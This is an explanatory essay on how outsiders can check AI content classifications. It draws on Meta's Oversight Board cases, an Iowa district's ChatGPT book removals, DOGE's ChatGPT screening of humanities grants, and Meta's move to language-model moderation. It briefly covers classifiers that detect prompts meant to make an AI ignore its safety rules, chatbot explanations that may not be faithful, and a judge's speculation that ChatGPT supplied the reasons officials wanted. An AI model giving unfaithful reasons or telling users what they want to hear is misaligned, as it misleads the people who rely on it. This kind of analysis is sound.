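# Who checks an AI system's content classifications when its deployer cannot explain them

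## What it means to check a classification nobody can explain

Content classification means sorting texts, images and requests into categories such as "allowed" and "forbidden". Social media companies, schools, government offices and AI developers now leave much of this sorting to AI systems. Here, a *classifier* is any AI system that does it, including a general chatbot answering a yes/no question. The *deployer* is the organisation that uses the classifier to make or prepare decisions, whether or not it built the system. The *content policy* is the written rule, law or instruction that the classifier should apply. Deployers often cannot explain a classifier's decision, but they and others may still be able to check whether it was correct.

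In April 2019 a Facebook user in the United Kingdom posted four screenshots of infographics on how to check one's testicles for lumps. Five years later Facebook's owner, Meta, removed the post under its policy on adult nudity and sexual activity. The user, a cancer survivor, appealed to the Oversight Board, which Meta created to review its content decisions. When the Board raised the case, Meta reviewed the post again, found no violation and restored it. According to the Board's *Testicular Cancer Self-Check Infographics*, it was unclear to the Board why Meta had removed the post after five years. The document also does not establish whether software or a person made the decision.

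The user could tell whether the removal was right because the policy has an exception for medical content and gives cancer prevention as an example. Meta could tell by looking a second time, and so could the Board. None of them needed to know what had caused the mistake, but without knowing that, nobody could say whether the next health infographic would also be wrongly removed. The Oversight Board's *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions* lists the same kind of mistake in 2026, when Meta removed an educational Instagram video on the anatomy of the vulva, then restored it behind a warning screen after the Board asked about it.

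### Secrecy, lack of skill, complexity

In 2016 the sociologist Jenna Burrell separated three causes of opacity, the inability to see how a system gets from input to output. A company may keep the system secret, the people who use it may lack the technical skill to understand it, or the system may work in a way that human reasoning cannot follow. *Data over dialogue* (2025) calls the third cause "cognitive mismatch". *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out that Burrell separated the causes because each needs its own remedy.

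If a classification cannot be explained only because the model is secret, access solves the problem. The vendor can publish the model and its test results, or let an auditor examine them under a confidentiality agreement. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) describes such a case, a program that courts use to estimate how likely a person is to reoffend. The program is proprietary, but its documentation indicates that it is not especially complex, so anyone with access could presumably understand it.

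A deployer may have all of a classifier's files but no employee who can understand them. Training or hiring can fix this lack of skill. *The Tyranny of Data?* (2016) recommends teaching computational thinking more widely and having independent experts advise the people the decisions affect.

Neither remedy does much about complexity. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) observes that a person with full access and every relevant qualification may still be unable to trace a decision, because the model has too many connections and weights for anyone to go through. *The Tyranny of Data?* recommended choosing simpler models and accepting that they might be less accurate. Using a chatbot as a classifier is close to the opposite of that advice. The chatbot will give a written reason if asked, but the reason may not be faithful, meaning it may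 not reflect what produced the decision.

A deployer that rents a classifier can face all three causes at once, and outsiders usually cannot tell which one applies. In October 2026 Meta's systems took down accounts belonging to the No Kings protest movement, which opposes some of President Trump's policies. The National's *Oversight board blasts Meta for removing content linked to 'No Kings' movement* (2026) reports that, after Meta's engineers investigated, a spokesman said a spike in an account's "reading" behaviour had triggered the removal. Insiders could therefore find at least the trigger, but critics who suspected deliberate suppression had only the company's explanation to rely on.

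### Testing answers without knowing the reasons

A checker can collect some posts, ask people who know the content policy to label each one, run the classifier on the same posts and count how often its labels match theirs. The people's labels are the *reference labels*. The checker doesn't need to look inside the classifier, so this procedure works equally well whichever of Burrell's causes applies.

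Philosophers have defended relying on such tests under the name computational reliabilism. On this view, people may justifiably believe an algorithm's output without understanding the algorithm, as long as it is reliable, meaning that it gives trustworthy results most of the time. *Beyond transparency* (2025) develops the position for algorithms in general. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) objects that when an expert and an opaque system disagree, the system's good track record is enough reason for the expert to defer only if the system is demonstrably more reliable than experts are, and that such cases are rare and hard to establish.

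The objection is even stronger for content classification because the reference labels are usually the experts' own answers. When people score a classifier against those answers, it can at best match the experts. A test can therefore support only a claim about how often the classifier disagrees with the reference labels on posts like those in the test.

A classifier that does well on a test may do worse on posts unlike those in the test. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) used 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets to train and test classifiers that recognise malicious prompts, such as attempts to make an AI system ignore its safety rules. Fomin measured success by AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen malicious prompt above a randomly chosen harmless one (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect). One classifier scored 0.997 on new prompts from datasets it had been trained on.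 When Fomin left each dataset out of the training in turn and tested on it, the score was 0.912. For the six datasets that came with their own test sets, accuracy fell by 1 to 25 percentage points.

The cause was a shortcut. Several of the datasets contained only malicious prompts and several only harmless ones, so a classifier could do well by recognising which dataset a prompt came from. For example, anything that looked like an email from the Enron collection was harmless. Fomin trained a second classifier to identify a prompt's dataset, and it was right 96.6% of the time. The ordinary test could not expose the shortcut, because the shortcut gave right answers there too. Leaving a dataset out of training did expose it, but that requires retraining the classifier, which an outsider generally cannot do.

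Without an explanation, people mainly lose the ability to tell whether a classifier reached its correct answers in a way that will carry over to new content. They can recover part of this by testing the classifier from outside. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, had a language model propose surface patterns that might be acting as shortcuts, each written as a small program that tests whether a text contains the pattern. They kept the patterns that were associated with a particular label in the training data, then checked whether the classifier used them by editing each pattern out of a text, while preserving its meaning, and seeing whether the prediction changed. The second step is needed because an association in the data does not show that a given model relies on it. In one collection of sentence pairs, for example, the word "never" is much more common where the sentences contradict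 each other, but a model may not use that word to make its predictions. Of ten patterns tested on that task, one model relied on nine and another on six. The method gives only a partial explanation, limited to patterns that a person or a language model has proposed.

Even a classifier that reaches the right answers for the right reasons can become less accurate as language changes. *HALTT* (2026) reports that studies consistently find hate speech classifiers do much worse on text far in time from their training data. *Hatevolution* (2025) tested language models on material from 2017 to 2022 and found that most got worse over those years at recognising hateful posts and better at recognising harmless ones. A single overall score could hide both changes. A test result can therefore go out of date, and a new version of the classifier needs a new test.

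### Four things "correct" can mean

So far, "the right answer" has meant the reference label. That label can come from at least four sources, which do not always agree.

One standard for checking a classification is the policy's wording. *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (2026) separates the task of judging whether a post breaks a written rule from the task of judging whether it is harmful when no rule is given. A classifier can be good at one and poor at the other. *RuleSafe-VL* (2026), a test for systems that moderate images with text, includes a task in which the correct answer for some cases is "underdetermined", meaning that the policy does not settle them. A change in the policy's wording can also make a correct decision wrong, even if the post and the classifier stay the same. For *Case as Judge* (2026), 20 expert moderators labelled posts from the platform RedNotes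 about antagonism between men and women, and the dataset pairs those labels with revised ones for a changed policy with new exceptions.

In practice, labels usually come from expert reviewers, and experts disagree. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) uses a dataset of posts from the social network Bluesky, which two annotators labeled using the same guidelines. They disagreed on 163 of the posts that Bluesky had moderated and on none of the safe posts. A third annotator settled each disagreement, and in the finished dataset the disputed labels look as certain as the others.

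Disagreement is also common outside the laboratory. *The Gray Area* (Alipour, Phadke and colleagues, 2026) examines 4.3 million moderation actions on 24 Reddit communities and finds that about one in seven belonged to a case in which moderators had taken opposing actions. Most of these disputes began with a bot and ended with a human, typically by restoring what the bot had removed. The one-in-seven figure may not hold for Reddit at large, because the communities had volunteered to publish their logs and were mostly political or controversial, and the logs stop in November 2022. The researchers also needed a reference label and used the last action in each case, which is reasonable but makes whoever acted last correct by definition.

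Reviewers can also depart from the published policy. In its 2026 decision *Posts Condemning Bus Harassment*, the Oversight Board told Meta to close a gap between its published rules and its internal guidance on covertly taken images. Sometimes a reviewer does not see the whole post. The Board's *Protect Speech During Awareness-Raising Events* describes a reviewer who judged a set of pictures about eating disorders with only the third picture in view.

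The people a post addresses or describes may read it differently from the rule-writer or the reviewer. According to an Oversight Board summary, Meta removed an Instagram post containing a word on its list of slurs, then restored it after accepting that the post used the word in an explicitly positive way. A reviewer with a word list and no knowledge of the community would have confirmed the removal.

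A platform can follow its own policy and still break a country's law. In October 2026, Brazil's top electoral court doubled a daily fine on Meta for failing to comply with an order about the display of political content, The National reported. The Oversight Board judges Meta's decisions against the company's policies, values and human rights commitments together. An error rate means little until the checker has said which of these standards the labels express.

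### One decision and a whole system

The appeal over the cancer infographics corrected one decision. A classifier or other automated system repeats a mistake whenever the same kind of content appears, and correcting each instance may leave the source of the mistake in place. Meta once kept a cartoon in a bank of images whose copies its software removes automatically. When 215 users appealed, 98% of their appeals succeeded, but the cartoon stayed in the bank until the Oversight Board took up the matter, according to Popular Science's *Facebook’s automated image removal system is flawed, says Oversight Board*.

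The *overturn rate* is the share of reviewed decisions that a reviewer finds wrong. A high overturn rate among appeals is a warning, but it does not measure the system's overall accuracy, because people appeal only when they feel wronged and have the patience, and someone whose forbidden post was left up has no reason to complain. To measure overall accuracy, a checker needs a random sample of all the system's decisions, including those to leave posts alone.

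Suppose a platform receives 100,000 posts, of which 100 are forbidden. The *prevalence* of forbidden content is then 0.1%. Its classifier flags 400 posts:

| | Forbidden | Acceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 320 | 400 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 99,580 | 99,600 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

The 320 acceptable posts the classifier flagged are *false positives*, and the 20 forbidden posts it let through are *false negatives*. *Precision*, the share of flagged posts that broke the policy, is 80 / 400, or 20%. *Recall*, the share of forbidden posts the classifier caught, is 80 / 100, or 80%. The *false positive rate*, the share of acceptable posts it flagged, is 320 / 99,900, or about 0.32%. *Accuracy*, the share of all decisions that were right, is (80 + 99,580) / 100,000, or 99.66%.

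Accuracy is close to useless when forbidden posts are rare. A classifier that flags nothing would be right about all 99,900 acceptable posts and wrong about the 100 forbidden ones, so its accuracy would be 99.9%. That is higher than the accuracy of the classifier that catches four forbidden posts in five.

The other figures are all true of the same classifier, and a vendor could honestly advertise any of them. "Wrong about only 0.32% of acceptable posts" sounds excellent. "Four out of five flagged posts were fine" sounds terrible. The reason is prevalence. If p is the prevalence, r the recall and f the false positive rate, then

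precision = p·r / (p·r + (1 − p)·f)

and when p is tiny, even a very small f lets the acceptable posts swamp the forbidden ones. Take the same classifier to a test set in which half of the posts are forbidden, say 50,000 out of 100,000. It catches 40,000 of them and wrongly flags about 160 acceptable posts, so that its precision is 99.6%. Test sets like that are not unusual (47% of Fomin's prompts were malicious). A precision of 99.6% in the laboratory and of 20% on the live platform can describe one and the same system.

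Checking precision takes fairly little work, because a reviewer need only look at the 400 flagged posts or a sample of them. Checking recall takes much more, because the 20 missed posts are somewhere among the 99,600 unflagged ones. A random sample of 1,000 unflagged posts would contain 0.2 of them on average, and about four in five such samples would contain none. Reviewers' mistakes also distort the results. If reviewers wrongly label one acceptable post in a thousand as forbidden, then labelling every post produces about 100 wrong "forbidden" labels alongside the 100 right ones, and the classifier's correct decisions on those posts are counted as errors.

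### Who does the checking

In a first-party audit, the deployer runs such tests itself. In a second-party audit, it pays someone to run them, and in a third-party audit, someone independent of it runs them. Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini (2022), in *Who Audits the Auditors?*, catalogued 438 people and 189 organisations that audit algorithms or do closely related work. They concluded that without common standards, outsiders can hardly verify a claim that an AI product has passed an audit of any of these kinds.

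Auditors with more access to a system tend to publish less about it. Costanza-Chock told Marketplace that internal auditors should in theory do an excellent job, but they do not tell the public what they find. Paid outsiders almost always sign non-disclosure agreements. Independent auditors are the ones who publish, but they have the least access. In the table's example, the deployer can draw a random sample from all 100,000 posts, while an independent researcher may have to rely on posts donated by users or on test posts, which alone are not enough to work out precision on the live platform.

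*Outsider Oversight* compares audits in finance, environmental protection and health and finds that their institutional design varies a great deal, so a regulator could give independent checkers more access than they have now. A deployer could also publish its own results in a form that others can test, and European Union law already requires platforms to report some accuracy figures. The Oversight Board has asked Meta to share its internal audits of both human reviewers and automated systems on hate speech. Earlier, after Meta's automated systems removed a breast cancer awareness post, the Board had recommended that the company continuously audit a representative sample of its automated removals. Meta replied that it already did this, but the Board notes that the company published nothing to demonstrate it.

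## Two public bodies that relied on ChatGPT: an Iowa school district and the US humanities grants

Meta's engineers could find what triggered its systems to take down the No Kings accounts, but a public body that types questions into a chatbot has no such engineers to ask. In 2023, an Iowa school district used ChatGPT, OpenAI's general-purpose chatbot, to decide which library books a new law forbade. In 2025, two US officials used it to label humanities grants for cancellation. Reporters checked the district's answers, mostly by asking ChatGPT again, and a lawsuit revealed the officials' method.

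### Nineteen books in Mason City

Iowa's governor, Kim Reynolds, signed Senate File 496 on 26 May 2023. The law required school library books to be "age appropriate" and free of "descriptions or visual depictions of a sex act". Schools had about three months to comply. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Why This School District Used A.I*, schools said the state had given them no guidance, and Iowa's education department did not plan to offer any soon.

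The Mason City Community School District decided that it could not read every book it owned, so it used ChatGPT to help choose which to remove, according to Popular Science's *School district uses ChatGPT to help remove library books* (2023). Administrators made a master list of commonly challenged books and struck off those challenged for reasons other than sexual content. For each remaining title in the district's libraries, they asked ChatGPT, "Does [book] contain a description or depiction of a sex act?" Nineteen titles got a yes and went into storage, including Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, Margaret Atwood's *The Handmaid's Tale* and Buzz Bissinger's *Friday Night Lights*, a non-fiction account of a Texas high school football team.

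The district was careful in some ways. It took its question almost word for word from the law, so ChatGPT was at least applying the real content policy. Bridgette Exman, the assistant superintendent in charge, considered the ban on books with sex acts "more objective" than the rule about age, which the district left to its educators. The district also protected some books by striking them off the list. Exman said that other Iowa districts were removing far more than 19 books, and that the law did not cover books people disliked for their treatment of race, the police or LGBT characters.

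But the question included only a book's title, not its text, so ChatGPT's answer depended on what it had absorbed about the book in training. Exman, a former English teacher, compared some of the answers with what she remembered of books she had read or taught. The district's teacher librarian then looked over the final list and found nothing surprising.

### What asking again can show

Popular Science asked ChatGPT its own question about the 19 titles. This time ChatGPT classified only four as having explicit or sexual content, six as having mature themes that were not necessarily explicit, and the other nine as having little or no explicit sexual content.

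Popular Science asked a different question from the district's, although Smithsonian magazine described its test as a repeat of the district's process. Popular Science asked whether any of the books contained "explicit or sexual scenes", and a book can describe a sex act without being explicit. Its other example has the same weakness, because both of ChatGPT's answers could be true. ChatGPT said that Khaled Hosseini's *The Kite Runner* had "little to no explicit sexual content" and, when asked again, that it describes a sexual assault.

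Two other tests were closer to the district's original use of ChatGPT. Hagy (2023), in *The Iowa school superintendent who used ChatGPT to ban books*, reports that the news site Insider asked ChatGPT the district's question three times and got contradictory answers. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An Iowa school district used ChatGPT* covers a single book, *Friday Night Lights*. The reporter asked ChatGPT whether the book depicts or describes a sexual act, and the answer was no. The newspaper also reviewed screenshots in which the district had received the answer yes.

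A contradiction like this proves that at least one answer is wrong, but not which one. If ChatGPT answers the same question about the same book ten times, with seven yeses and three noes, at least three of those answers are mistakes. The share of the less common answer is therefore a lower limit on the error rate for that book. The actual rate could be higher because the more common answer may be the wrong one, and even ten identical answers may all be wrong. Researchers who test classifiers measure this kind of consistency systematically, but they have to measure correctness separately.

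The reporters' tests also do not show what caused the contradictions. A chatbot's wording is partly random, and small changes in a question can change the answer. OpenAI also revises the model from time to time, so the *Inquirer* may have used a different version from the district's.

Only somebody who knew the book could tell which answer was right. Bissinger told The Philadelphia Inquirer that it "depicts no sexual acts whatsoever". As the author he is not a neutral judge, but he knows what is in the book. By then the district had specialists reading the flagged books, and after the newspaper published its story, the district put *Friday Night Lights* back. By the district's own later judgment, at least one of the 19 books was a false positive. ChatGPT and the librarian had missed the error, and so had Exman, who had read the book years earlier "for joy".

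Reading 19 books is a manageable way to find any that were wrongly flagged, and it would have been manageable before the removals too. But the librarian reviewed only the final list, so that check could not catch books that ChatGPT had wrongly cleared, and the district never asked about books missing from the master list. Exman told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the law held teachers personally liable for giving students access to forbidden books. If so, nobody was looking for the mistakes most dangerous to teachers. The district may not have minded much, since Exman said its goal was "a defensible process" that showed good faith with little time and effort, which is a lower standard than accuracy.

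The district had described the removals as provisional and said the books would stay in storage until the state gave clearer guidance. A federal judge blocked the law's book provisions in December 2023, an appeals court lifted the block in August 2024, and the judge blocked them again in March 2025.

### "Does the following relate at all to DEI?"

The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) is a US federal agency that funds scholarship, archives, museum work and public education. In early April 2025 the government cancelled more than 1,400 of its grants, worth over $100 million. Scholarly associations, the Authors Guild and several individual grantees sued. Colleen McMahon, the federal judge who decided the case, used emails, spreadsheets and sworn testimony to reconstruct how officials chose which grants to cancel, in *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment*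 (McMahon, 2026).

In January 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to end grants connected with "diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI), a broad term for efforts to include groups that have faced discrimination. The orders did not define the term, as the American Council of Learned Societies' *Memorandum in Support of Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) points out. Staff at the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) rated each grant awarded since January 2021 as high, medium, low or "not applicable".

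Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which Trump had set up to cut spending, then took over. Both were in their twenties, and neither had worked in government, managed grants or reviewed humanities projects. Fox had already searched the grant descriptions for words such as "tribal", "immigrants" and "gay". He then used ChatGPT to look for a connection to DEI in grants that the staff had rated "not applicable".

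Fox gave ChatGPT the short description of each project from the agency's spreadsheet and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He told it to answer factually in under 120 characters, starting with "Yes." or "No." and followed by a brief explanation. He did not define DEI for ChatGPT, and the government admitted that he was unsure how ChatGPT understood the term. Fox and Cavanaugh did not read the grant applications.

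Mason City had at least copied its question from the law, while Fox's question had no written policy behind it. The words "at all" meant that even the slightest connection was enough for a "Yes", and nearly any humanities project involves somebody's history, culture or identity. Nobody had defined what would make a "Yes" correct, so an error rate would have meant little.

The agency had something close to reference labels. Its staff had looked at these grants and set them aside, so every "Yes" from ChatGPT contradicted the rating of people who knew the programme. They disagreed partly because the staff had rated how far a grant promoted DEI, whereas ChatGPT had to say whether it related to DEI in any way. Fox could still have asked the staff to explain a few dozen of the disagreements, but he was looking for more grants to cancel, and each disagreement gave him another.

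Some of ChatGPT's answers also broke the prompt's rules. Its reason for flagging a history of plastics in American cities ran to about 175 characters, well over the limit. A list of court exhibits from the American Council of Learned Societies (2026) includes the prompt's last line, which the ruling leaves out. It told ChatGPT not to use the phrases "this initiative" or "this description". Both phrases appear in answers the judge quotes. Anyone skimming the spreadsheet could have seen that ChatGPT did not reliably follow its instructions, though this doesn't show whether its labels were right.

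### How many grants, and which ones

Rogelberg (2026), in *DOGE cancelled a $349,000 grant to replace a museum’s HVAC*, reports that DOGE ran 1,163 grants through ChatGPT, which flagged 1,057 of them. The total should be 1,162. The exhibit list gives that figure, and the ruling cites rows 2 to 1163 of the spreadsheet, which is also 1,162 grants.

McMahon also gives 1,057, but as the number of grants that the government marked as DEI and then terminated, and she cites the final list of terminations. Fox had built his final lists by merging ChatGPT's answers with the staff's ratings, so the ruling does not quite confirm that ChatGPT itself answered "Yes" 1,057 times.

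If it did, it answered "Yes" for 91% of the grants, and a "Yes" carried almost no information. Let p be the share of the grants that relate to DEI, under any definition. Even if ChatGPT never missed such a grant, the precision of its "Yes" answers could not exceed p / 0.91, or about 1.1 times p. If half of the grants relate to DEI, for example, a grant picked at random would relate to DEI 50% of the time, and a grant marked "Yes" at most 55% of the time. Anyone can notice this by counting the answers, without reference labels or knowledge of the humanities.

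ChatGPT's answer may not have mattered much to the grantee. By Rogelberg's figures, ChatGPT answered "No" for about 105 grants, but the officials spared only about 40 of all the grants awarded under President Biden, so most of the projects it had cleared must have lost their funding too.

One of the flagged grants gave the High Point Museum in North Carolina $349,000 to replace its ageing heating and cooling system. ChatGPT's stated reason was that better preservation conditions fitted the goal of "providing greater access to diverse audiences". Rogelberg found 11 grants for such equipment in the spreadsheet, of which ChatGPT had flagged only two. The other flagged grant was for a museum in Vermont, and the stated reason was environmental sustainability. Comparing similar items is a better test than repeating one question, because it uses answers the deployer actually relied on. The grant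 descriptions differed, so the comparison does not prove that ChatGPT's classifications were inconsistent, but neither reason explains why these two projects should count as DEI when the other nine did not.

Judge McMahon lists many more examples. ChatGPT flagged an edition of the surviving laws of ancient Rome because it "contributes to understanding Roman history and law". It flagged the digitising of old Boston Pops concert broadcasts on the grounds that sharing cultural heritage promotes diversity. McMahon chose these examples to make a point, so they don't show how common such answers were. A random sample of the 1,162 could have shown this, but the ruling does not report one.

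She also compares two projects about veterans. One was a discussion series on Chinese American veterans of several wars, and ChatGPT answered "Yes" because recognising their contributions was in line with DEI. The other offered war literature to veterans, serving members of the military and, in separate forums, the West Texas community. ChatGPT answered "No" because the project "focuses on veterans". The judge saw the veterans' ethnicity as the difference. The comparison is weak as an experiment because there is only one pair and the projects differed in other ways. A stronger test would change only the ethnic group in a single description and check whether the answer changed.

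### What officials said under oath

Fox testified that he used ChatGPT to "highlight why" a grant might relate to DEI. Asking for arguments on only one side would be a poor way to find out whether it did. When a lawyer asked whether he had done anything to ensure that ChatGPT's interpretation of DEI would not discriminate by race, Fox said no.

Fox also defended particular answers. One grant would have paid for a documentary about the Colfax massacre, in which white attackers killed Black people in Louisiana in 1873. ChatGPT had flagged it because the event "significantly impacted Black civil rights". Fox agreed with the label, saying, "It's focused on a singular race." He also agreed with the label for a film about Jewish women whom the Nazis used as slave labour. So the person using ChatGPT's answers thought at least some of those that critics found absurd or offensive were correct.

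The agency's acting chairman, Michael McDonald, came closest to checking the output, though nobody had told him that the reasons on the spreadsheet came from ChatGPT. He read some of them, and on 1 April 2025 he wrote to Fox that where the reason showed no DEI component, there was "no justification for canceling the project's funding". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his advice. When lawyers took McDonald through examples at his deposition, he disagreed with several. He said that ChatGPT's reason for flagging a project to digitise books with movable flaps "mischaracterizes the grant".

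McDonald's objection shows that written reasons can be useful even if they aren't faithful. ChatGPT's sentence about flap books may have had nothing to do with what produced the "Yes", but it still let a knowledgeable reader see that the "Yes" had no good support. McDonald lacked the power to act on this, and in the same email he told Fox that it was "your decision".

### Whose classifications they were

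McMahon ruled for the grantees on 7 May 2026. She held that the cancellations violated the First Amendment because the government had punished private speech for its viewpoint and its association with the Biden administration. She also held that they violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection because the government had used race, religion, sex and similar traits to choose which grants to cancel, and that DOGE had no legal authority to cancel NEH grants.

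The government argued that any sorting by viewpoint was ChatGPT's doing. It said Fox had used the chatbot only to identify what in a grant description might relate to DEI, and Fox himself called its answers an "intermediary step". The argument has some merit, since officials routinely search files with software without treating every result as a decision. If Fox had checked each answer against the description and thrown out the bad ones, ChatGPT's mistakes would have done little harm.

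The argument needed evidence that Fox had done so, and the judge found none. The government could not name one grant that Fox had let continue after reading ChatGPT's reason and disagreeing with it. He had pasted the reasons word for word into his spreadsheets. A log of the answers he had overruled, if there had been any, would have been the government's best evidence. Even then, the defence would have both helped and hurt the government, because a smaller role for ChatGPT in the decisions would have meant a larger one for Fox.

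DOGE had chosen the tool, written the question, set the criterion and adopted the answers. When the government does that as part of an official action, McMahon wrote, "those classifications are the Government's own for constitutional purposes." She compared the government to lawyers who file briefs citing cases that a chatbot made up. Courts sanction those lawyers even when they blame the chatbot.

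This reasoning also does not depend on whether ChatGPT's explanations were faithful to how it classified the grants. The judge wrote that in hundreds of instances ChatGPT had flagged a grant solely because it involved a particular race, sex or other protected trait, and her evidence was the reasons ChatGPT gave. Those reasons cannot establish what happened inside the model, but the court was judging the government's reasons, and the government had adopted ChatGPT's. Fox had them in front of him when he put grants on the list, and he endorsed several of them under oath.

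The ruling offers less evidence about ChatGPT's reliability than its list of strange examples might suggest. McMahon mentions the tool's "hallucinatory propensities", meaning its tendency to make things up, and writes that it would "hardly be surprising" if ChatGPT had inferred from the repeated requests that the officials wanted reasons to call grants DEI, and had supplied them. She cites no test or expert for this, and none of her holdings depends on it. The wording of the question is a simpler explanation for many of the answers.

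The judge also did not decide how often the labels were wrong. The government had objected that the grantees could not sue as a group because the court would have to check whether each grant had been properly labelled. She replied, "It did not matter whether the characterization was correct." The government had cancelled grants because it believed they expressed a disfavoured view, and it would have lost on that ground even if every label had been correct.

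Much of the ruling does not depend on ChatGPT's involvement. DOGE lacked authority over the grants regardless of how it chose them. The government cancelled several hundred grants without marking them as DEI, and the court struck down those cancellations because the government had targeted the grants as "Biden grants". The equal protection holding rests partly on Fox's keyword list. In July 2025, before the judge knew that anyone had used ChatGPT, she found that the cancellations probably violated the First Amendment.

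Some of the government's arguments had nothing to do with AI. It said that a new administration may set its own priorities and need not pay for every kind of speech, and the Supreme Court has accepted versions of that principle. McMahon accepted it for future grants, within the limits of the law. But these grants had already been awarded, and Congress had told the agency to support work reflecting the country's diversity, including minority and tribal cultures. The government also said that McDonald had made the final decisions, as he testified, but McMahon gave more weight to his email.

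The ruling binds the parties but not other judges, because it is the decision of a single trial court. It concerns constitutional limits on government, so it does not settle whether a private company is responsible in the same way for a classifier it rents. OpenAI was not a defendant, and the court did not consider whether a chatbot's maker shares responsibility for such uses.

### What the lawsuit brought out, and when

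Mason City told reporters which tool it had used and what it had asked, and outsiders could try the question within days. In the humanities case, this information took far longer to come out. The letters to grantees cited the agency's needs and priorities and the President's agenda, and did not mention ChatGPT. When the grantees sued in May 2025, the government first produced 27 documents as the full record of its decision, none of which mentioned keyword searches or AI.

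According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald*, the government resisted searching DOGE's records until the judge ordered it to in December 2025, and she had to order it again in February 2026 to hand over documents. The government eventually released about 3,700 more documents. Fox, Cavanaugh and McDonald testified in January 2026, nine months after the cancellations. Some messages were permanently lost because officials had used the messaging app Signal with automatic deletion switched on. The judge declined to punish the government for this because the grantees had won without the messages and had not shown that officials deleted them to hide evidence.

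The lawsuit produced evidence that no other check in either case could have: the exact prompt, ChatGPT's answers, sworn statements about what officials had and had not read, and a public copy of the spreadsheet, which let a reporter count the heating systems. This happened only because people with lawyers were willing to spend a year on the case. Courts also look for what the law makes relevant, and here the law made accuracy irrelevant, so even this very full record contains no measured error rate.

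The judge let the grantees who sued represent nearly everyone who had lost a grant in the mass cancellation, so her ruling also helped grantees who had not sued. She ordered the government to withdraw the termination letters and notify every affected grantee. She did not order immediate payment, because claims for money under a grant agreement may belong in a different court. By then the High Point Museum had recovered about 70% of its grant through a termination clause.

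The Free Speech Center's *Judge rules Trump administration’s cancellation of humanities grants was unconstitutional* reported that it was not immediately clear whether the government would appeal. The National Endowment for the Humanities has since begun restoring the grants, according to the center's *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* (2026).

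## Meta measures its own mistakes

The lawsuit over the humanities grants produced thousands of documents but no error rate. Meta publishes an error rate for its own decisions. Since December 2025, it has estimated the share of removed posts on Facebook and Instagram that had broken its rules, a measure called precision. Over the same period, it has been shifting work from human reviewers to large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots.

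### Replacing reviewers with language models

For years Meta combined older, narrower software with human reviewers. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) describes a plan to move to language models over the next few years and keep people for the most sensitive and difficult decisions. In March 2026 the company added that it would rely less on the outside companies that supply many of its reviewers (Meta, 2026). Accenture is one of these companies, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026).

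The change went faster than "the next few years" suggests. heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026) summarises a Financial Times report from June. By then, language models were handling half of the requests that human reviewers used to handle, and Meta wanted them to handle 90% for some types of content by the end of the year. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* places the first half of this shift in 2025, which would be before Meta announced the rollout. The Financial Times's sources said the main motive was to save billions of dollars, which Meta denies. According to Social Media Today, Meta's moderation staff in the European Union fell from about 7,700 in March to about 5,900 in its next report.

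According to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), the company compares a model's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers and deploys the model only once it has consistently done better than current methods. Apparently, the experienced reviewers' decisions serve as the reference labels, and the model has to match them more often than the existing mix of ordinary reviewers and older software does. A model can therefore pass without being as good as the experts.

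That is a reasonable rule for choosing between two imperfect systems, but it cannot expose mistakes that the experts make too. According to heise, Meta trained the models partly on human reviewers' past decisions in appeals. If Meta's reviewers tend to misread some kind of post, the model may learn to misread it too, and then pass the test because the experts make the same mistake. Meta also told staff to switch from Google's Gemini to its own model, Muse Spark. Gemini's results are weak evidence of Muse Spark's accuracy, so the new model needs its own test, and Meta says it tests every model.

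Meta published impressive early results in March. One system caught more than twice as much forbidden sexual solicitation as the review teams did and made over 60% fewer mistakes. Another stopped 5,000 attempts a day to trick people into giving away their login details, none of which any review team had caught. Meta did not report how many harmless messages the second system also stopped, so its accuracy is unclear. Both results were hand-picked examples. Across Meta's tests since March, according to The Decoder, language models have on average made 13% fewer mistakes than people and caught 10% more violations.

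### Estimating precision

Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains how the company calculates its published figure. Meta draws a sample of the content it has removed, and people label each item as breaking the rules or not. Two people may label the same item, and if they disagree, a third decides. Meta uses the share of the sample judged to break the rules as its estimate for all removals.

Meta then puts a 95% range around the estimate. If it repeated the whole exercise many times with fresh samples, about 95% of the ranges should contain the true figure. In Meta's example, a precision of 98% to 99% means that between 9,800 and 9,900 of every 10,000 removals were right. (The page actually has "incorrectly identified" at this point, which must be a slip.)

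In the third quarter of 2025, precision, the share of removals that were correct, was above 90% on Facebook and above 87% on Instagram. In the same paragraph, Meta reported that it had wrongly removed less than 0.1% of everything people had posted. Both figures describe the same mistakes, but the first is based on removals and the second on all posts. Nightingale reports in *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement mistakes* that Meta counted more than 36.5 million wrongful removals on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram.

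By the end of the first half of 2026, precision averaged around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). The report's overview gives these as single figures, without a range or a sample size. For a simple random sample of n removals with measured precision p, the range is roughly

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

With 1,000 labelled removals and a precision of 91%, the 95% confidence interval is plus or minus 1.8 percentage points, or 89.2% to 92.8%. To narrow it to half a point either way, Meta would need to label about 12,600 removals. Meta's real calculation is probably more complicated, since it samples posts in many languages.

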